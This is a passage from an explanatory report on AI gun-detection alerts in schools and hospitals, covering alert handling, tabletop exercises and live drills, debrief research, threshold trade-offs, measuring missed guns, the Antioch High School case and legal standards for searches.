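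Alert fatigue can affect responses to rare alerts too. When Baptist Health once ran an active shooter exercise, staff barely reacted, because they had been through so many fire and infant abduction drills that they assumed every code was a drill. Its security manager, Michael D'Angelo, then banned drills of the active shooter code, so that staff who hear it know the danger is real. But this means they will first follow the procedure during an attack.

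### What security and accreditation bodies ask for

Hospital guidance focuses more on preparation than on who makes the final decision. In 2022, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, introduced standards that called for a named leader of violence prevention, a yearly review of risks, incident reporting and staff training. A set of design guidelines calls for a way to detect weapons at every emergency department entrance, according to Health Facilities Management's *Health care security experts weigh in on metal detector usage*.

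A 2023 draft guideline from IAHSS, the professional association for hospital security, suggested signs offering a hand-held wand or a visual check to people whose medical devices a scanner might affect, Security Magazine reports. For patients who keep threatening staff, Mayo Clinic's *Security and screening* recommends a committee from several disciplines, which could also review flags.

California will soon require some of this. Its safety regulator must adopt rules by 1 March 2027 that require hospitals to scan people at the main, emergency and labour entrances. Trained staff who are not health care providers will run the scanners, and hospitals must offer another kind of search to anyone who refuses the scan. Signs must say that nobody will be refused medical care.

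The law exempts ambulance entrances, yet McGuire and colleagues found much higher weapon rates among badly injured patients, many of whom arrive by ambulance. The American College of Surgeons describes one protocol that fills this gap. A security officer scans the patient with a wand on arrival and then checks their belongings in the trauma bay. If the officer finds a gun, the officer shouts "Gun" and wraps it in a towel while the team briefly stops work. Care resumes at the words "We are Safe".

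The law also lets anyone who sets off a scanner leave with the object and come back without it. This works for a visitor with a pocket knife, but a confused patient carrying one could wander off with it and never return.

### One agitated patient at the door

Suppose a man of about 60 comes into an emergency department late on a Saturday with his daughter. He is sweating, swearing and unsteady, and the scanner flags something at his waist. When the guard asks him to lift his jacket, he refuses and tries to push past.

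The guard stays a few steps back from the patient, moves other people away and calls the charge nurse within about 15 seconds. Nobody calls police yet, because nobody has seen a weapon and the patient hasn't attacked anyone. The guard asks the patient's daughter what is on her father's belt. She isn't sure, but says he has diabetes and was fine an hour ago.

The guard might think he is drunk. The nurse recognises that he may have low blood sugar, which can cause confusion and aggression and can be fatal. Sugar often reverses it within minutes. The object could be an insulin pump or a knife. The nurse decides to treat him in a room beside the entrance instead of sending him back through the scanner. The guard stays close while the daughter persuades him to sit down and lift his jacket.

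If it is a pump, the guard steps out and the nurse tests his blood. If it is a folding knife, the guard labels it and locks it away, and treatment starts at once. If he still refuses and is getting worse, the physician decides whether he is too confused to make the choice and whether staff should hold him briefly to search and treat him. The emergency department search policy of Western Health, an Australian hospital group, similarly tells clinical staff to seek the patient's consent and lets only security staff use the wand.

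If the patient pulls out the knife, the guard takes charge. Everyone backs away, and someone calls police and tells the dispatcher that the patient is probably having a medical emergency. The nurse stays within earshot with the glucose ready, so treatment can begin as soon as the knife is out of his reach.

By midnight the patient may be embarrassed and apologetic. The charge nurse should record that low blood sugar caused the behaviour, and shouldn't flag him as violent. A warning to check his blood sugar first would protect him and the staff at his next visit.

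## What can a tabletop exercise show?

A tabletop exercise can show whether people agree on who does what after an alert, and whether the written procedure covers awkward cases. It can't show how quickly or accurately they would act in an emergency, because participants only talk about what they would do. A site therefore has to test its phones and software separately.

Staff can disagree about a procedure for years without noticing, because so few alerts lead to a police call. After the Kenwood incident, the district gave two different accounts of whether a principal should contact the school resource officer. A tabletop exercise that put this question to the principal, the officer and the safety office together would probably have revealed the disagreement within minutes.

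Real incidents in Maryland have exposed other gaps of this kind. In one, staff lost time by calling a non-emergency line instead of 911, according to a review submitted to the Maryland Center for School Safety, a state agency. In another, a message telling parents about a lockdown went out late, partly because it was unclear which office should send the first one. An exercise could reveal both problems if participants had to say which number they would dial and which messages they would send.

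### How HSEEP and CISA organise an exercise

The US government's standard method for emergency exercises is the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). FEMA, the federal emergency agency, was still maintaining HSEEP in June 2026, when it asked for public comment on the programme's paperwork in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

The manual *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) has planners start with specific, measurable and time-limited objectives. In its example, the staff of an imaginary city must send a public alert within 15 minutes of learning about a chemical spill. For gun alerts, an objective might be that the security team tells the police dispatcher and gets an acknowledgement from every recipient within two minutes of cancelling an alert.

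The planners then write a scenario, a simulated sequence of events. A facilitator presents it and keeps the discussion on the objectives while evaluators take notes. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Tabletop Exercise Program Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) asks evaluators to record who made each decision, what led to it and how they made it, without prompting the players.

Players receive new information at planned times. For exercises where people respond in real time, HSEEP calls each new message an inject and lists its time, sender, recipient and expected response. Planners can make the same kind of list for a tabletop exercise. If they write down the expected response beforehand, evaluators can't decide afterwards that whatever the players did was right.

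As soon as the exercise ends, the players discuss what went well and what went badly. Planners call this discussion a hot wash. The evaluators then compare the players' decisions with the written plan, look for the cause of each gap and write an after-action report. An improvement plan gives each correction an owner and a deadline.

CISA, the federal agency that sponsored the virtual school shooting described earlier, publishes ready-made exercises that organisations can edit. It offers more than 100 sample manuals (CISA, 2023) and runs free monthly workshops on using them. The exercise in its *High School Active Shooter Tabletop Exercise Situation Manual* (2024) takes a morning, with an hour each on the warning signs, the attack and the aftermath, followed by a 25-minute debrief. It includes useful questions about who contacts the school resource officer and whether anyone watches the cameras.

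A school would have to change two things to use the exercise for AI alerts. The attack begins with loud popping noises and screams, so players have little reason to doubt that it is real. Under the ground rules, all players also receive information at the same time, so the exercise can't reproduce the problem at Kenwood, where police came because safety staff knew about the alert's cancellation and the principal didn't.

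### A 30-minute exercise for a camera gun alert

The exercise below has seven players: an employee of the monitoring firm, two reviewers from the district's security team, the principal, a basketball coach, the school resource officer and a police dispatcher. One person facilitates and two evaluate. The scenario is set at 6:40 on a Thursday evening, when 40 students are at the school for practice.

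The facilitator hands out each new fact on a card, only to the players who would know it. Those players write down what they would do before anyone speaks, so the evaluators can count disagreements that a confident principal might otherwise suppress. Players can then pass on information only by naming the person they are calling and speaking to that person.

The facilitator spends two minutes on the rules, and the five facts take 15 minutes.

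| Minute | New fact | Decision tested | What the evaluators time or count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The monitoring firm gets a blurred picture of someone near the gym with a long, dark object | Whether to discard it or forward it, and how to describe the doubt | Time until the firm decides, and whether its message mentions that the picture is unclear |
| 5 | Everyone on the list gets the alert, but the first reviewer does not answer | Who takes over, and after how long | How many players name the same backup, and how long each would wait |
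| 8 | The second reviewer sees on video that the object is a camera tripod and cancels the alert. The principal and coach do not get the notice | How to find and tell the people who missed it | How many people still believe the alert is active, and the time until the last one learns otherwise |
| 11 | The coach, who has seen only the picture, calls 911 and reports a person with a gun | What the dispatcher asks, and who tells the officers | Time until the officers hear about the cancellation, and whether anyone tells them that the caller saw only a picture |
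| 14 | Another camera clearly shows a man with a pistol at a side door | Whether to lock down and send police despite the earlier cancellation | Time until someone orders a lockdown, and how many players apply the old cancellation to the new alert |

Players may make good decisions that stop the scenario from unfolding as scripted. If the security team phones the coach at minute 9, the facilitator can say that the coach had already dialled 911. If the firm discards the blurred picture, the evaluators record that decision and the exercise continues as though the firm had forwarded the alert.

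At minute 11, the dispatcher should ask whether the coach saw the gun in person, then call the security team. If the players can't get a correction to the officers within three minutes in a quiet room, they would probably struggle to do it in the four to six minutes available at Kenwood.

The last fact is the hardest to handle because the dispatcher may just have told the officers that there is no gun. A caller who says "the alert at the school" could mean either alert, and a late message about the tripod might make the officers turn back when there is a real gunman. Whenever players mention an alert, they should say which camera it came from and at what time.

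The district should sometimes end the exercise with another harmless object instead of a gun. If the second alert is always real, staff will learn to expect a gun, even though alerts rarely require police.

This leaves 13 minutes for the hot wash. The facilitator could begin by reading out the written answers, since the differences between them are the most useful result. Nobody should criticise the coach for calling 911, because the card required it. It is more useful to ask why the coach still had only the picture three minutes after the cancellation.

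### Do debriefs improve performance?

Fairly good evidence supports holding a discussion afterwards, which researchers call a debrief or after-action review. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 participants in total. People who debriefed did better than those who didn't by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. Without three unusually large results, the average was 0.54.

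Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the first figure as an improvement of about 25%. This corresponds to a gain in rank, from the middle of the comparison group to above about 75% of it. It doesn't mean people worked 25% faster or made 25% fewer mistakes.

Keiser and Arthur's later meta-analysis of 61 studies found a larger average effect, 0.79 standard deviations, according to Muñoz et al. (2022). ACU, an Australian university, rates the quality of the meta-analysis as fairly low. Keiser and Arthur did not analyse how much the results varied between studies, and their checks for publication bias, journals' tendency to favour successful results, were mixed.

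Debriefs in the 2013 analysis lasted 18 minutes on average, so a 13-minute hot wash is a little short but not unreasonable. Debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. The average effect was 1.07 in studies where someone rated performance and 0.58 in those that used objective measures. A school should therefore count missed cancellations rather than ask staff whether they feel better prepared.

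These studies measured the benefit of reviewing something people had done. People only talk in a tabletop exercise, so the benefit of reviewing one may be smaller. Many of the studies also didn't assign people to groups at random. Of the 46 samples, 40 came from simulations, but the six from real settings had a similar average effect, 0.56.

It is harder to show that exercises improve the response to real emergencies, because few organisations have enough similar emergencies to compare. CISA's virtual shooting didn't show this either, because it didn't compare trained and untrained staff. Exercises can still expose problems. In Baptist Health's active shooter exercise, for example, staff barely reacted.

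For AI alerts, debriefs will probably help most with handovers, such as agreeing who phones the dispatcher. They are less likely to help a reviewer tell a clarinet from a rifle, which takes practice with many pictures and quick feedback. The reviewer could at least learn from a debrief to ask for video before deciding.

People who rarely handle alerts need exercises most. On the earlier assumptions, Baltimore County's central team handled about 19 alerts a week, so it could regularly discuss real ones. A principal received about six a year and might never have dealt with a failed cancellation. Participants in the studies debriefed about three times on average, so a single exercise when a principal starts the job is probably not enough.

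### Testing the alert path outside school hours

Evaluators in a tabletop exercise time a conversation, so the times they record are probably shorter than those in a real emergency. Players have the facilitator's attention and a card that is easy to read, while a principal at home may have a phone on silent, a child asking for dinner and a small picture of what seems to be a gun. Players also know that the exercise is about guns, so it shows little about how they would react after months of false alarms.

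In HSEEP, a "drill" tests a single function under realistic conditions against a set standard. A district could run one on the alert path, which covers every step from the software's flag to the officers' radio. It would do this in the evening or during a holiday, when no students are in the building.

First, the district tells the monitoring firm, the police and everyone on the alert list the evening of the test, but not the exact minute. A dispatch supervisor stays on the phone throughout so that nobody sends a patrol car. Everyone also learns a phrase that stops the test at once if a real emergency begins.

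The seller then feeds a saved picture, clearly marked as a test, into the system at the point where the software would normally raise a flag, so nobody has to carry a replica gun, which a neighbour might report. Recipients use their own phones wherever they are, including parts of the school with poor Wi-Fi. Half of them enlarge the picture before the reviewer cancels the alert, so the exercise can test whether they still notice the cancellation.

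The evaluators record when each phone receives the alert, when its owner opens the alert, and when the owner acknowledges the cancellation. They also record how long the cancellation takes to reach the dispatcher, who reads it back. Because the picture is marked as a test, the results show how well the messages and screens work but not how well reviewers recognise guns.

One successful test is weak evidence that the path works. If the path fails one time in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. After 12 monthly tests without a failure, the district could only conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 22%. A year of weekly tests without a failure would lower that limit to about 6%.

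But weekly test alerts could teach staff to ignore real ones, as frequent drills did at Baptist Health. To avoid this, the district could have software silently check each week that every phone can receive a message, and test staff only a few times a year. The silent check would find a dead phone or a wrong number, but not a principal who overlooks the cancellation.

### Keeping children out of realistic drills

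Schools can run all of these exercises without students. Nearly all American schools hold active shooter drills, and Congress ordered a study of how the drills affect children and staff. The study's report came from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It advises schools to put avoiding harm first and to entirely avoid drills with realistic simulations or deception. It also recommends that drills suit the children's ages and take account of past trauma. Education Week (2025) notes that research on the drills is limited.

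A school should therefore never send students a fake gun alert to see how they react. To practise a lockdown, teachers can tell children beforehand that it is a drill and calmly show them where to sit, without gunshot noises or anyone playing an attacker. The advice doesn't mean that schools should stop practising altogether. The National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025) treats that question as outside the committee's remit.

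The same concern applies to false alarms. Children in a lockdown caused by a mistaken alert believe the danger is real, just as they would in a deceptive drill, and nobody can warn them beforehand. A school that bans deceptive drills but accepts frequent false lockdowns exposes its students to much the same fear.

Staff can find exercises distressing too. A teacher who has lived through a shooting may not want to spend half an hour imagining another, so planners should describe the scenario in advance and let staff opt out.

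### Which findings should go to the seller?

After an exercise, the district has to decide whether each problem came from its own procedure or from the product. If another trained person following the written procedure would probably make the same mistake when looking at the same screen, the seller may need to change the display. If the participant didn't know the procedure, or the procedure didn't cover the situation, the district should correct that itself.

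| Finding | What the district or police should change | What to ask the seller for |
|---|---|---|
| Players name three different backup reviewers | Write one name and one substitute into the procedure | Nothing |
| The coach calls 911 after seeing only a picture | Take coaches off the alert list, or train them to call the security team first | Control over who receives pictures |
| People miss the cancellation while looking at an enlarged picture | Phone anyone who has not acknowledged it | A cancellation notice that covers the picture |
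| Players confuse the first alert with the second | Give the camera and time in every call | A number on each alert that also appears on its cancellation |
| The reviewer can't judge a blurred picture | Check the camera's position and lighting | A few seconds of video with every alert |
| The dispatcher doesn't ask whether the caller saw a gun | Add the question to the dispatcher's script | Nothing |

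Several findings need both kinds of correction, because a seller may take months to change its software. Until then, the district has to rely on phone calls. The improvement plan should name someone to follow up with the seller, set a date for an answer, and schedule another live test once the seller delivers the change. Otherwise the district may list the problem as solved when it has only sent an email about it.

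A tabletop exercise can't justify asking the seller to raise or lower the detector's threshold. The planners invented the blurred tripod and the man with the pistol, so the exercise contains no evidence about how often the software mistakes one for the other. That evidence has to come from real alerts and from tests with the actual cameras.

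## How do incident reviews change the detector?

After an incident review, a site may change the alert threshold, ask the seller to retrain the software, move its cameras or rewrite its procedure. Reviews are good at reducing false alarms, which staff always see, but much worse at reducing misses, because a gun that raises no alert usually leaves nothing to review.

### From a closed alert to an update

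In Oviedo, Florida, ZeroEyes' software and analysts mistook a clarinet for a rifle, and a school locked down. After a lockdown like this, someone has to save the video, including a few minutes on either side of the alert, before the cameras record over it. The reviewers also need the software's score, the threshold and software version in use, and a log of who opened the alert and what they did next.

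Someone then labels the outcome, and a single label of "true" or "false" can make the detector less accurate. After the shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Omnilert's software raised alerts about guns held by police officers, who were no threat to the school. If staff had marked those alerts "false" and Omnilert had trained its software on the labels, the software could have become worse at detecting pistols. The label therefore needs one entry for what the object was and another for whether anyone was in danger. Staff should also be able to answer "unknown".

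Training labels should come from what people later found out, not from the reviewer's first verdict. In an article on VOLT AI and Omnilert, Education Week (2025) reports that "validator decisions are continuously analyzed" to refine the software. Those decisions are easy to collect as labels, but they can be wrong. In the Oviedo case, the analysts confirmed the clarinet as a gun, and software trained on their verdict would become more likely to repeat the mistake.

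The right remedy depends on the cause.

| What the review finds | Remedy | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Many different harmless objects score just above the threshold | Raise the threshold | Guns with similar scores stop raising alerts |
| One kind of object keeps fooling the software | The seller retrains it on labelled pictures of that object | The software gets worse at detecting guns that look like the object |
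| No camera running the software had a clear view of the gun | Move a camera, or switch detection on at more of them | More cameras produce more false alarms |
| People acted on an alert that someone had cancelled | Change the procedure or the screens | Staff forget the new rule |

Retraining is more selective than raising the threshold, which affects every object the cameras see. The seller adds pictures of clarinets, labelled as harmless, to the training examples and adjusts the model until it gives them lower scores. The seller also needs to include pictures of rifles held in the same position, or the model may give a lower score to anything long and dark at someone's shoulder. Neither remedy would fix a failure like the one at Kenwood, where staff had already cancelled the alert and most of the corrections concerned who receives alerts and how they handle them.

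The seller should test the new version on old recordings before releasing it. The clarinet should no longer raise an alert, and every gun that the old version detected should still raise one. The site should withhold some recordings from the seller, because software usually does better on pictures it was trained on than on new ones.

The new version can then run alongside the old one for a few weeks so that staff can compare the two without anyone acting on the new version's alerts. After that, it can go live at a few schools, with the old version ready to be restored if something breaks.

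After an update, someone has to keep monitoring the detector for longer than seems necessary. If musical instruments cause ten false alarms a year in a district, there is about a 43% chance of a month without one even if the update did nothing.

### What happens when a site raises the threshold

Suppose that 100 guns appear in view of a large network of cameras over several years, and that we somehow know about all of them. The numbers below are invented.

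| Threshold | Guns detected | Guns missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 | 10 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 500 | 14% |
| 90% | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% |
| 95% | 40 | 60 | 20 | 67% |

If the site raises the threshold from 80% to 90%, false alarms fall by four-fifths, which staff would welcome, and precision nearly triples, but missed guns double from 20 to 40.

The higher threshold avoids 400 false alarms but misses 20 more guns, one for every 20 false alarms avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a false alarm. If each one brought armed police, some sites might accept the extra misses. If a reviewer dismissed nearly all of them in ten seconds each, the site would miss 20 more guns to save a little over an hour of work. So a site with good reviewers should usually keep the threshold fairly low and put its effort into the review.

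### Nobody labels the guns that raised no alert

The site can't fill in the "guns missed" column. Reviewers' labels show how many alerts were right and how many were wrong, but nobody looks at the video that raised no alert. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. If doctors biopsy only the patients who test positive, they never find out how many cancers the test missed.

Two quantities are at stake. If TP is the number of guns that raised an alert, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of guns missed, then

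precision = TP / (TP + FP)

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

Labelled alerts give the number of true positives and false positives, which is enough to calculate precision, but not the number of false negatives. A site that tunes its detector only on alerts can therefore see its precision rise every year while its miss rate gets worse.

Each round of retraining can make the detector miss more guns. For example, the software flags a phone, a reviewer labels it harmless, and the next version gives lower scores to small dark objects in people's hands, including some pistols. Those pistols no longer raise alerts, so reviewers never see them, and the next round of training has no examples to correct the mistake.

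A site that has labelled every alert above 80% can check what it would have missed with a 90% threshold by counting the confirmed guns that scored between 80% and 90%. This count is only a partial guide, because most schools have few confirmed guns and the labels don't cover guns that scored below 80%.

### What San José's figures say about misses

Some cities have enough gunfire to make such counts useful. San José, California, began a trial of Flock Safety's gunshot sensors in February 2023 and published the results. Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024) found no other city that requires its police to disclose such figures. The counts below come from the City of San José's *Annual Data Usage Report for Gunshot Detection Technology* (2024).

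| | 25 February to 7 July 2023 | 8 July to 31 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gunfire that police learned of only from the sensors | 61 | 111 |
| Gunfire that police also learned of another way | 6 | 4 |
| False alarms | 42 | 9 |
| Police couldn't tell | 20 | 17 |
| Missed gunfire | Not counted | Not counted |

Flock recalibrated the system between the two periods. Wired reports that confirmed gunfire rose from 50% of alerts to 81%, while false alarms fell from 34% to 7%. Those percentages exclude the ten cases that police also learned about in another way, but including them changes little.

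Part of the recalibration was to raise the confidence that at least three sensors must reach for a sound to count as a gunshot, from 85% to 90%. The higher threshold alone would probably cause more misses, but the sensors detected more confirmed gunfire afterwards, about 4.5 incidents a week compared with 3.5 before. That is mildly reassuring, though the recalibration may have improved the sensors in other ways, or there may have been more shooting in the second half of the year. Independence Day also fell in the first period, so fireworks could have caused some of the 42 false alarms if the sensors were running that night.

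These figures can't be used to calculate a miss rate. The sensors picked up 115 confirmed incidents in the second period, but the table doesn't show how many occurred in total. The city did not calculate one, because the sensors' range varies with buildings and traffic. It did find that the system had missed a shot fired directly underneath a detector.

The ten cases that police also learned of another way could have helped estimate the miss rate. Suppose 911 callers had reported 30 more confirmed shootings within range of the sensors, and the sensors had detected none of them. Police would then have known of 40 shootings without the sensors' help, and the sensors would have detected ten of them, or 25%. The real number of such reports may be much lower, but the city's report doesn't give it. The report recommended that police look for better ways to evaluate the false alarm rate, although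 the miss rate was the bigger gap.

Police could also have replayed the 67 confirmed gunshots from the first period at the 90% threshold and counted how many the system would have missed. They could not have tested a lower threshold this way, because the system doesn't store most sounds that fall below its threshold. This protects residents' privacy, since street microphones can pick up conversations, but it leaves little evidence of the gunshots the system missed.

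The labels could also be wrong. A police employee listened to each recording and decided whether it was a gunshot, so a firework that the software misclassified could fool the employee too. In New York, the comptroller counted the shootings that officers confirmed after arriving at the scene, which made up only 13% of ShotSpotter's alerts in June 2023. The gap between 13% and 81% may be due more to how the two cities confirm gunshots than to differences in the quality of their sensors.

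### How to find missed guns

The most direct method is a staged test, in which staff walk past the cameras with a replica gun when the building is empty, after warning police and neighbours. They vary the distance, the lighting and how they hold the gun, including low against the leg. The Californian district that tested Omnilert with armed officers in 2022 found that one car park camera detected nothing, a fault that a review of alerts could not have revealed.

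A small test gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the software misses five of 50 staged guns, its true miss rate in those conditions could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Missing 20 of 200 narrows the range to about 6% to 15%. Fifty walks past one camera are also weak evidence about the other cameras. But the site can run every later version of the software on the same recordings and find out within a day whether an update misses guns that the software used to detect.

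People in staged tests know they are supposed to show the gun, so these tests probably underestimate misses in real attacks. Sampling video that raised no alert avoids this problem, but guns are so rare that even a large sample gives a weak estimate of misses. Baltimore County's school district connected Omnilert's software to more than 7,000 cameras, Matthews reports. In an eight-hour day, 7,000 cameras would record about 20 million ten-second clips. If staff watched 10,000 of them at random and found no gun, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three clips in 10,000, or about 6,000 clips that day, contained one.

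Sampling clips that scored just below the threshold makes more sense, because missed guns are more likely to be there. Staff might check a few hundred a month. If they find a gun, the threshold is probably too high. Finding only harmless objects such as phones gives them a little more reason to trust it. This method misses guns that the software scored very low or that were out of every camera's view.

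Guns that people find in other ways fill some of that gap. When a teacher, a tip or a walk-through scanner leads to a gun on campus, staff can trace its owner's movements through the camera footage. If the gun was visible and raised no alert, the software missed it. If the gun stayed in a backpack, the software made no error, but the site still had a gun that its cameras couldn't detect. The site should therefore record two miss rates, one for guns in clear view and one for every gun known to have been on the premises. The dispute over Antioch centres on the difference between these rates.

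### Why did the cameras miss the gun at Antioch?

On 22 January 2025, Solomon Henderson, 17, opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, wounded Antonyous Henin in the arm, and then killed himself. The school district's Omnilert system, which had been running since February 2024 under a two-year contract worth about $1 million, raised no alert before the shooting.

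The district's spokesperson said that Henderson "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to the complaint quoted in WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*.

Omnilert says its software did not malfunction. In a statement published by WPLN News, the company said the district had chosen to run the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. Omnilert also believes Henderson kept the gun hidden until he began shooting. The same camera later detected guns held by police, which the company regards as proof that the system worked.

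These accounts call for different corrections. If Henderson was in the picture but too far away, a closer or sharper camera or a lower threshold might have helped. If the camera was pointing elsewhere, no change to the software would have helped. The alerts about the officers' guns show that the camera and software could detect a gun held openly in front of them, but not whether they could have detected a pistol at Henderson's distance. Someone could settle the matter by standing where he stood with a replica and looking at the camera's picture, but the public accounts mention no such test.

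Henin sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that installed the system, on 1 May 2026 in Davidson County Circuit Court. His complaint, quoted by NDTV, alleges that Omnilert "knew, or reasonably should have known" of the limits it failed to disclose. It also accuses Omnilert of selling a defective product and misleading buyers with phrases such as "unparalleled reliability", and System Integrations of negligence in setting up, testing and maintaining the system.

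Omnilert may be right about the camera, but it may also have told buyers too little. When the system went live, Omnilert announced that it would be "up and running throughout the district". A parent who read that would probably not have guessed that three-quarters of the cameras at Antioch would not be used to detect guns. But the district knew which cameras it had chosen, and it shares responsibility for the gap.

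Henin's lawyers also point out that after the shooting, Omnilert removed claims of reliability from its website and added a warning about false alerts. They treat these changes as an admission. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of liability, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. The same fear could discourage a seller from writing an honest incident review.

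More cameras might not have saved anyone at Antioch. Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that Omnilert's chief executive told CNN the system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a gun. Henderson fired his ten shots in 17 seconds. If he kept the pistol hidden until he started firing, help would probably have come too late even if a camera had been pointing straight at him.

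### What Nashville changed

The district added Omnilert's software to more cameras. Undark reports that the company now recommends switching it on at every eligible camera where feasible. The wider coverage should help if a future attacker walks down a corridor with a rifle.

Within days of the Antioch attack, the district made a change that fits the attack better when it began installing Evolv's walk-through scanners at the school's doors. Nashville Scene reports that 10% of students in the pilot needed a second search and that none had a weapon. The school board extended the scanners to every high school, at $1.25 million a year, and later approved them for every middle school, according to WTVF's *Metro Nashville schools to install weapons detection systems in all middle schools*.

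Hoodline's *Weapon Scanner Nabs Nashville Dad With Gun at Glencliff School* (2026) makes clear that the district's new Evolv scanners found the six guns detected by March 2026. SecurityInfoWatch instead credits a system "similar" to the one that failed, and treats the finds as evidence that the technology works when cameras are well placed. Because the scanners found the guns, the finds don't show whether the cameras have improved. They also don't show that six shootings were prevented, since people carry guns for other reasons, and the man in Hoodline's headline had come to handle school paperwork for his children.

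In *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, Landymore quotes Chris Smith, one of Henin's lawyers, asking about camera detection, "Why is this any better than a metal detector?" A camera is worse than a metal detector at finding a hidden pistol, but it is more useful in a car park or against someone who shoots his way in through a side door.

Escalante's parents sued the district in June 2025, partly because the detector had failed, according to Nashville Scene. The school board approved a $300,000 settlement for the family.

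### Hempfield's trial of a Wi-Fi detector

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested Wi-AI, a gun detector that the company CurvePoint was still developing. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the objects they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for the patterns that a hidden gun would produce.

In December 2025 CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said the system had reached 95% accuracy in laboratory tests, with a 4% false alarm rate. He admitted that a real school might contain weapons or hiding places the software had not been trained on (Reese, 2025, *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*). The company installed sensors at five doorways. It expected 15 districts to take part, and they would sign a full contract only if the system met agreed performance targets.

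The software did not reach that level at Hempfield, where it confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said in November 2026, as quoted by TechSpot. Smith blamed "environmental challenges" and said Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment.

Accuracy was a poor target in any case. If fewer than one in 1,000 people who enter carry a gun, a detector that never raises an alert is more than 99.9% accurate even though it misses every gun. A contract should set separate limits for misses and false alarms.

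Even the 4% false alarm rate from the laboratory would have been hard for schools to manage. The superintendent of Chartiers Valley, the first district to join the pilot, described 1,000 students arriving at a high school within 20 to 25 minutes. At that rate, the detector would falsely flag about 40 of them, or one every 30 to 38 seconds. Staff would have to search every flagged student or start ignoring alerts.

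The pilot was also better suited to reducing false alarms than to finding missed weapons. According to CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*, the plan was to collect training data for 30 to 60 days as students and staff came in. Nearly all of that data would have come from unarmed people. It could help the software recognise a water bottle, but measuring missed weapons would have required someone to carry guns or replicas through those doorways after hours. The published accounts give no figure for missed weapons. When the pilot began, CurvePoint had not yet tested the system on 3D-printed guns.

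The pilot still worked rather well as a way of buying technology. Hempfield kept its walk-through detectors and ZeroEyes cameras while it tested the new system, so students never depended on the new system. The district had agreed to pay $60,000 a year for three years, and it will get back what it paid. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the district was spending $121,000 from a federal grant on walk-through detectors for its five elementary schools.

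### Who owns the labels and approves an update?

The site's contract with the seller should give the site ownership of the video and the labels. Ownership should include a usable copy of each alert with its score, software version and outcome. Without these copies, the site can't have anyone else check the seller's figures, and it loses its alert history if it changes sellers.

The seller needs some of this material to retrain its software. But a school's video shows children, so the contract should limit what the seller may keep, for how long and for what purpose. For one of its detection trials, the City of San José requires its Cybersecurity Office to approve how a seller stores personal information.

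Keeping old cases for testing conflicts with deleting pictures of students. Staged recordings ease this conflict because they show only adults who agreed to take part, so the site can keep them for years. The site can delete most clips of students once staff have labelled them and any complaint or lawsuit is over.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee outside review. The Oakland Police Department's *October 3 Meeting Packet* contains a policy that restricts all data from the city's gunshot sensors to official use and bars public review. Schools could follow San José, which publishes counts but not recordings. The counts give residents most of what they need to judge the system.

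The site's head of security should approve each update after seeing how the new version performed on the old recordings. Changing the threshold needs particular care because it determines how many extra misses the site will accept for fewer false alarms. The people who answer to parents or patients should make that choice, rather than the seller making it for all its customers in a routine overnight update. The seller should still be free to restore the previous version immediately if an update stops the detector from working.

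A seller that judges its own updates will tend to make the detector raise fewer alerts, because customers complain about false alarms but seldom learn of misses. This is a risk even though the seller has good reasons to improve its product and usually understands the software better than anyone else. After a widely known miss, the seller also has a legal reason to define the failure narrowly. According to Omnilert, its software missed nothing at Antioch, where a student died, because the gun was never in view. That may well be true, but a performance report based on this account would record no misses that day.

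The district buying the detector isn't neutral either. Nashville's district chose which cameras would run the software, and officials who have spent $1 million on a detector may be reluctant to show that it fails. A university or a state school safety agency could design the staged tests and keep the recordings that the seller never sees. Small districts can't afford this on their own, but a state could test each product once for all its schools. Each district would then have to test only its own cameras, in its own corridors and lighting.

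## What do the law and official guidance require?

No US state appears to require a person to confirm an AI weapon alert before a school locks down or calls police. American law mostly applies later, when police stop someone, staff search a bag or a school suspends a student. An alert can help justify a stop or a search, but it can't replace the hearing a public school must give a student it wants to suspend. The European Union has stricter rules on automated decisions, but they may not cover gun detection by cameras.

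### When may police stop and search someone?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts require more evidence for more intrusive searches and seizures, and they give school staff more freedom than they give police.

| Action | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Police briefly stop someone | Reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime |
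| Police pat someone down | Reason to think the person is armed and dangerous as well |
| Police arrest someone | Probable cause, a higher standard |
| School staff search a bag | Reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime or a broken school rule |
| School staff search under a student's clothes | Reason to suspect danger, or that the item is hidden there |

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Officers frisked him and found one. The Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because nothing showed that the caller was reliable, and it refused to relax the standard for reports of guns. It left open whether officials in schools and airports could search on weaker evidence.

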